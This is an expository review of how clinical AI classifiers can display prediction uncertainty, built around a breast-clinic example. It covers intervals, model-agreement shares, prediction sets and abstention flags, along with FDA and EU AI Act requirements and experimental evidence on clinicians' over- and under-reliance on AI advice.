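Suppose the breast clinic's developers rebuild their classifier 200 times, each time with a different training sample and random seed. The original classifier gave the woman a probability of 0.80, and the clinic refers patients at 0.30. The screen could show her result in six ways.

| Display | What the radiologist sees | Question it answers | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
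| Interval | 0.22 to 0.94 | How far could the estimate move in another build? | All values in the range are equally likely |
| Distribution | A curve with most estimates above 0.6 and a tail below 0.30 | Where do the estimates cluster? | The peak is her true risk |
| Share of rebuilt models | 184 of 200 (92%) refer her | Would another build give the same advice? | She has a 92% chance of cancer |
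| Prediction set | "Malignant", 90% coverage | Which diagnoses can the model not rule out? | This answer is 90% certain for her |
| Flag | "Do not rely on this result" | Should a person decide without the model? | Results without a flag are safe |
| Past accuracy | 12 of 15 test women with similar scores had cancer | How often have such scores been right? | The 15 women had images like hers |

The interval and the prediction set can both be correct, even though the interval makes her result look almost worthless and the set makes it look settled. The set is computed from one fixed network and a cutoff based on past patients, so it does not reflect the variation among the rebuilt models.

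*Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) notes that an interval that crosses the threshold marks an ambiguous decision, so an interval is easiest to use when shown next to the threshold. The woman's interval crosses 0.30, but it doesn't show that only 16 of the 200 models gave estimates below that. The share of models does show this, so it is the most direct answer to whether her referral depended on chance. However, it ignores how far each estimate is from the threshold, so estimates of 0.31 and 0.95 count the same.

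Prediction sets are the easiest uncertainty display to oversell. *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023) recommends them as a way to answer a patient who asks "Are you sure?" For a patient with a headache, the model would give a shortlist of possible causes instead of a single diagnosis of migraine. Developers can also adjust the method to keep dangerous causes on the list even when they are unlikely. But the paper calls the result a rigorous assessment of uncertainty "for each individual", when the guarantee holds only on average across patients.

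A flag is quick to read, but it doesn't show why the model is uncertain. The radiologist might need to repeat a blurred scan, or to ignore the classifier because it was trained on too few women like the patient. Kompa and colleagues note that the software can still display the model's output beside the flag, since the flag is meant to make a person look again.

Developers also need a rule for when the flag appears. *Effective sample size* (2023) converts the spread of a prediction into something close to a "number of patients like you". If the woman's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.18, a simple version of the calculation is

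0.80 × 0.20 / 0.18² ≈ 5

Her 0.80 is therefore about as uncertain as a proportion observed in five patients. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, that a model should abstain when this number is below ten, so the clinic would flag her result. A patient could easily mistake the five for a count of real women in the records.

Past accuracy avoids the problem of an unobservable individual risk because it is based on what happened to real people. It is also uncertain. If 12 of 15 women had cancer, the exact 95% interval runs from 52% to 96%. Riley and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer recurrence model tested on new patients. Among those with an estimated risk of 0.8, the interval for the observed risk was 0.78 to 1.00. Among those with an estimated risk of 0.2, it was about 0.25 to 0.45, which excludes the estimate.

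### The radiologist, the hospital and the patient

For the radiologist deciding whether to refer this woman, the most useful additions to her score of 0.80 are the share of rebuilt models that agree with the referral and the record for similar scores, with a flag if the image is unlike those in the tests. Chua, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare*, likewise argue that users need to know both a model's general accuracy and the confidence in each prediction. Developers have seldom designed displays with this in mind. In the 30 studies that Loftus and colleagues reviewed, researchers rarely used uncertainty estimates to build trust among clinicians or patients.

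Clinicians may also reject a display that looks vague. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) surveyed 42 nurses, who disliked a basic form of interval and responded better to narrower, calibrated ones. One said a smaller range would make her more inclined to use the tool for diagnosis. This preference gives developers a reason to make intervals look narrow, even though a model trained on few patients often needs wide intervals to reflect its uncertainty accurately.

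A hospital buying a model needs to know how many of its patients would have intervals that cross the threshold, whether those patients come mostly from one group, and how the model performed elsewhere. Barreñada and colleagues accept that benefit across the population is sufficient reason to use a model. A hospital can agree and still ask the seller for the information needed to compute each patient's interval. According to Riley and colleagues, most models let users calculate only a single estimate. The hospital can't compute the interval without the rebuilt models or equivalent information from the developers.

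Riley and colleagues consulted groups of patients and members of the public, most of whom wanted to be told the uncertainty in predictions about themselves. A group concerned with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, thought that doctors should include uncertainty intervals when explaining treatment choices. One representative recalled a consultant giving a patient a "70% chance of survival". The representative said that knowing the range around that figure might have changed the treatment and would have helped the family weigh its benefits against its side effects. They also called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of the uncertainty, but accepted that some would not want the details, particularly if only one treatment was available.

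People who join such groups may want more information than most patients do. *Effective sample size* cites research suggesting that confidence intervals hardly change how patients perceive their risk and can make them worry more. An international collaboration on decision aids also advises caution, because patients may find this uncertainty distressing and hard to understand. Riley and colleagues therefore don't recommend telling every patient by default, but they say the information should exist so that a doctor can give it to a patient who wants it. A doctor could tell the woman that the computer's result supports doing a biopsy, that a few versions of the program disagreed, and that the biopsy will settle the question.

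### What makers must tell users

The most relevant US text is a draft from the FDA, the agency that regulates medical devices. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued in January 2025, is non-binding and marked "Not for Implementation". It defines transparency as making important information both accessible and understandable in use. It recommends that makers describe to the agency the device's outputs, its intended users, and how its results fit into clinical work. If users can choose between preset thresholds, makers should also describe the range of performance at each one. These recommendations cover applications to the FDA, so they don't by themselves ensure that a radiologist sees an uncertainty interval.

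The guidance still appears to be a draft in December 2026. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for the fiscal year that ended in September, and MedTech Dive reported that finishing it depended on resources. In an August discussion paper (2026), the agency asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The paper sets no labelling rules.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. Article 13 requires the instructions for high-risk systems to state the level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, makers must also report performance for specific groups of people and give users the information they need to interpret the output. The article doesn't explicitly require a range for each patient's result, so a maker could report the classifier's average accuracy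 and still show the woman's 0.80 without one.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, and HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* lists medical devices among those products. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where those laws already contain similar rules on AI. The duties on makers of diagnostic software in 2028 could therefore be narrower than those in Article 13.

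## Does showing uncertainty improve clinicians' decisions?

Showing a model's uncertainty helps patients only if it leads doctors to make better decisions. In recent experiments, confidence scores were more likely to change how often people followed a model than to improve their diagnoses. Lay volunteers showed the clearest gains in accuracy, and most of the studies of doctors were small.

### Accepting right answers and overruling wrong ones

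The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes as accepting correct AI recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini call over-reliance on a model *misuse* and attribute it to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. They call under-reliance *disuse* and attribute it to doctors' attachment to their own first opinion.

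Suppose the breast classifier is right about 80 of 100 women, and three radiologists use it. There are only two possible diagnoses, so a radiologist who overrules a wrong answer always reaches the right one.

| Radiologist | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 | 74 |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 68 |
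| C | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 | 84 |

If an uncertainty display leads A to behave like B, she follows the classifier less often and makes more mistakes. If it leads her to behave like C, she also follows it less often but makes fewer mistakes. B and C accept the same number of answers, so the overall acceptance rate doesn't show which change occurred. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes an experiment that produced the first kind of change. Hedged wording lowered users' confidence and acceptance without improving their accuracy.

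### Trust and behaviour can diverge

Researchers often ask physicians how much they trust a model. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI outlines on MRI scans, with or without information about uncertainty. With uncertainty information, their average trust was higher (3.8 versus 3.2 out of 5) and their average review time was shorter (39 versus 45 seconds). These differences could mean that the physicians had learned to spot bad outlines quickly or that they had stopped looking carefully.

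People can follow one source of advice more often than another but report trusting it less. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants were more likely to agree with the AI's advice than with a standard scoring rule, the Centor score, but they reported less trust in some versions of the AI. According to the review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, trust averaged 4.95 for the Centor score and 4.65 for the AI when participants also saw the AI's performance figures. The experiment included only correct AI advice, so it couldn't show whether participants would have overruled a mistake. Clinicians in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* made more accurate estimates with a model's help, but their reported trust in it did not improve.

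Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that expressing uncertainty as a numerical range lowered the public's trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements lowered it more. The participants were members of the public judging published figures, so the result may not apply to doctors making diagnoses.

### 272 people guessing incomes

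*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws on a study of 272 participants to recommend how AI tools should inform physicians. It reports that showing a system's performance on similar past cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not. Showing past performance was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

The participants were not physicians. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same study, since it has the same number of participants and largely the same research team. In that paper, American adults recruited online judged whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from facts such as age, education and working hours. Each participant did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after every case whether their answer was right.

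The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. On four of these, its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both below its 80% average, which was a useful warning. On the other four, both figures were above average and therefore misleading. The table shows the groups' scores and their odds of accepting the AI's advice, relative to people who saw only its answer.

| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of accepting correct advice | Odds of accepting wrong advice with a warning | Odds of accepting confidently wrong advice |
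|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Stating the overall accuracy raised the odds of accepting right and wrong advice by similar proportions, though the increases for wrong advice could be due to chance. The other two displays helped people tell right advice from wrong when the warning was accurate, but also made them more likely to accept advice that was confidently wrong. If someone accepts 75% of confidently wrong advice (odds of 3:1), multiplying those odds by 2.79 raises acceptance to 89%, and multiplying them by 1.88 raises it to 85%.

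These results do not support Gurney and colleagues' claim about confident errors. Showing accuracy on similar people may have done less harm than showing a confidence score in those four cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither display could have warned participants, because the researchers had chosen cases in which both were misleading.

The gains were also small. Showing the confidence score raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over working alone, and showing the AI's accuracy on similar people raised it by 3.5. Each gain amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. Showing accuracy on similar people added 2.5 points over showing only the AI's answer, but that difference could be due to chance, as its standard error was about 1.7 points. The AI alone would have got 32 of the 40 right, one fewer than the best group's average.

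Radiologists would find it harder to learn when to believe such a display, because they may wait weeks for a biopsy result and may never find out what happened to a woman they did not refer. A small clinic also has few similar cases. Behzad and colleagues trained their model on about 138,000 people, whereas the breast clinic might have only three earlier lumps like the woman's, and the screen would show 100% if the classifier was right about all three.

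*Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI* (Cabitza, 2026) proposes comparing such a raw local figure with a Bayesian estimate that also uses a prior belief. For example, if the developers expected 80% accuracy and gave that expectation the weight of ten earlier cases, three right out of three would become 11 out of 13, or 85%. A large gap between the two figures is a sign that the local evidence is too thin or misleading.

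### Clinicians shown confidence scores

The experiment closest to the breast clinic is reported in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025). Twenty-eight US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was trained on a public dataset of 780 images and was 81% accurate. Each clinician read ten images without the AI, ten with its diagnosis, and 30 with its diagnosis and probabilities. Some of those 30 also showed the suspected location of the tumour.

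When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted its suggestion less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probability. When it was 90% or higher, none of these measures changed significantly.

Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that high confidence reduced accuracy by encouraging over-reliance, but the p-values behind this conclusion are probably misprinted. They report that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). If both p-values were right, the standard error of the second estimate would be about 32 times that of the first. If the p-values were swapped, the standard errors would be almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.7 percentage points. The fall in accuracy would then be statistically significant only with low confidence, perhaps because those images were harder.

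The study's design could not establish whether showing uncertainty improves clinicians' decisions. Clinicians always saw the diagnoses alone before they saw the probabilities, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The researchers also did not assign high and low scores at random.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's diagnosis and an uncertainty score. The model was wrong about six images, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses to those images (40%). The score therefore did not prevent over-reliance, but the study does not show whether the score reduced it, because no group saw the diagnoses without scores.

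The experts then saw which parts of the image made the model uncertain. This generally raised their confidence in correct diagnoses and lowered it in wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. For wrong diagnoses with low uncertainty scores, the effect was mixed. In four responses, confidence in the wrong diagnosis rose because the explanation matched the expert's own doubts.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites more encouraging evidence from a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues, which found that adding confidence scores to AI assistance improved diagnostic accuracy.

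### Doctors who ignore the signal

In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) tested four junior radiologists on 300 cases each. The radiologists recorded a reading, saw the AI's marks on the image and a malignancy risk score from 0 to 100, and could then revise their reading. Their AUC rose only from 0.830 to 0.840, while the AI alone scored 0.859. A rule that generally took the more severe of the radiologist's and the AI's readings scored 0.884, so the AI's output contained useful information that the radiologists did not use. Recording a reading first may have made them less willing to change it.

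A model can also help doctors recognise uncertainty without making their diagnoses more accurate. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, medical experts worked on 200 cases with ConfiDx, a language model built to recognise and explain diagnostic uncertainty. They recognised uncertainty 10.7% better and explained it 26.3% better with the model, but their diagnostic accuracy barely changed.

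The experts' first diagnosis was wrong in 38 of the cases, and ConfiDx disagreed with 28 of these. It also disagreed with 14 of the 162 correct diagnoses. The experts were therefore wrong in two-thirds of the cases where ConfiDx disagreed with them, and in about 6% of those where it agreed. Disagreement was a strong reason to reconsider a diagnosis, but knowing that a diagnosis may be wrong does not reveal the right one, and ConfiDx alone was less accurate than the experts.

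Recognising uncertainty may still be useful if it leads a doctor to order the right test. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to show when a tool is useful to clinicians.

Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes an experiment in which exaggerating an AI's confidence improved people's answers. The AI was better at the task than they were, but they had given too little weight to its confidence when it was stated accurately. By contrast, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved accuracy when 184 people solved logic puzzles. Exaggerating confidence is a bad choice for a small clinic, because its classifier may be no better than the radiologist, who needs to know when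 it is unsure.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI probabilities and compared their judgements with those that would make the best use of the available information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also didn't account for the overlap between the two, which were both based partly on the same image.

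At a breast clinic where a third of the lumps are malignant, a radiologist and a classifier might both estimate a 60% risk of cancer from the same jagged margin. If the radiologist treated the two estimates as independent evidence, she would count the margin twice and put the risk at 82%. Similarly, if a blurred image lowers both her confidence and the classifier's, she may count the classifier's low confidence as a second reason for doubt.

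Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score is also less useful when the same cases are hard for both the model and the clinician. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. The cases in which the AI had low confidence were also hard for them. If a lump is hard for both the classifier and the radiologist to identify, a low-confidence warning gives the radiologist a reason to order a biopsy or ask a colleague, but looking at the same image again may not help.

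The published account of a randomised study of 227 radiologists, probably the same research, suggests a different use of confidence. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar described a system that shows the AI's output depending on how confident the radiologist and the AI are. Errors fell by ten percentage points when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. When both are uncertain, the radiologist would need help from another source.

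### Deferring to a confident error

Doctors can also follow advice they would have rejected if they had read the image alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

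*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI markings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers became much less likely to rate the scan as unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly with a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | With a false AI finding |
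|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience protected readers completely in the aneurysm study but only partly in the mammogram study. Each percentage for brain scans is based on only 30 readings.

A wrong probability can mislead in the same way. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed simulated breast cases with either an accurate or a deliberately wrong risk estimate. They chose the right management in 84.0% of 150 assessments with accurate estimates and 67.3% of 150 with wrong ones. Residents early in their training were affected most. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that nurses shown misleading predictions also misclassified emergencies in routine cases,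 and did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong.

These experiments tested the effects of wrong advice, not ways of showing uncertainty. They show how much harm a display could do if it made wrong advice look more reliable, as the confidence score did in the income study.

### Intervals, prediction sets and abstentions

There is much less evidence about the other displays. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell and colleagues, 2024), volunteers given prediction sets that grew when the model was less certain were more accurate than those given sets of a fixed size with the same coverage. The tasks included labelling everyday images and text, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis.

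*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that it is still unclear how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty. This is particularly relevant to the breast clinic, where there are only two diagnoses. A set containing both doesn't narrow the radiologist's options, whereas a probability would at least show which diagnosis is more likely according to the classifier.

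Prediction sets could be more useful when there are many possible diagnoses. An abstract in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* (2026) describes a model for skin pathology. The model's prediction sets included the minority's diagnosis in 64.3% of 56 cases where five pathologists split three to two. The sets may therefore alert a pathologist to a reasonable alternative, but according to the abstract, only use in practice can show how they affect pathologists' work.

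No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 measured whether doctors diagnose better with intervals, prediction sets or abstentions than with a plain result. The nurses who disliked wide intervals in the urinary-infection survey were stating a preference, and clinicians may like a display that doesn't improve their decisions.

### From simulated cases to practice

The experiments with doctors mostly took place in simulated or retrospective settings, where no patient's treatment depended on the answer. *Calibrating Reliance* covers more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, but uses controlled simulations. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that their online experiment lacked the pressure, emotional involvement and workflow of a real clinic.

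The choice of cases also matters. In the mammography study by Ahmadinejad and colleagues, one in five cases had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Radiologists who expect so many cancers may respond to a high risk score differently from those who see hundreds of healthy women in a row. The researchers also excluded cases that experts had originally rated "probably benign", for which a good measure of uncertainty might have been especially helpful.

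In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A radiologist might become more suspicious if errors were that frequent in practice, or less attentive if they were rare. The simulations show that doctors can misuse a model's advice, but not how often this harms patients.

### What doctors have not been shown

The confidence scores in these experiments do not measure the uncertainty that comes from training on few patients. Rezaeian and colleagues displayed the probabilities of one trained network. Wang and colleagues used an uncertainty score based on how well one model could reconstruct an image from its own internal features. The junior radiologists in the mammography study saw one risk score from a fixed system.

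The income study could have shown variation between models, because its AI was a random forest, whose trees are usually trained on different resamples of the data. But participants saw only the trees' average probability, not how much the trees' predictions varied. The spinal tuberculosis study may have partly shown such variation, since uncertainty about an outline can be calculated from the spread among several networks or from one network's probabilities.

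We know of no study that showed clinicians how a model's diagnosis of a patient changed when developers retrained the model with different patients, seeds or hyperparameters. One may exist, but we have no evidence that this information would improve clinicians' decisions.

Showing uncertainty could matter most when the displayed prediction is confident but wrong. Suppose the clinic's classifier gives a lump a 0.95 probability of malignancy, but 80 of 200 rebuilt models classify it as benign. The high probability is a reason for the radiologist to accept the diagnosis, while the disagreement is a reason to look again. After looking again, she might correct an error, or she might overrule a correct diagnosis and miss a cancer.

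Researchers could find out which happens more often by randomly assigning radiologists to see the classifier's answer alone, the answer with its confidence score, or the answer with the share of rebuilt models that agree. They would count accepted right and wrong answers separately. The study would need about 94 judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 40%.

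If the classifier gets eight of the clinic's 75 test images wrong, the study would need at least 12 radiologists in each group, and more in practice because judgements of the same eight images are not independent. The researchers would also need more patients, because adding radiologists would not show whether the result applies to other kinds of error.
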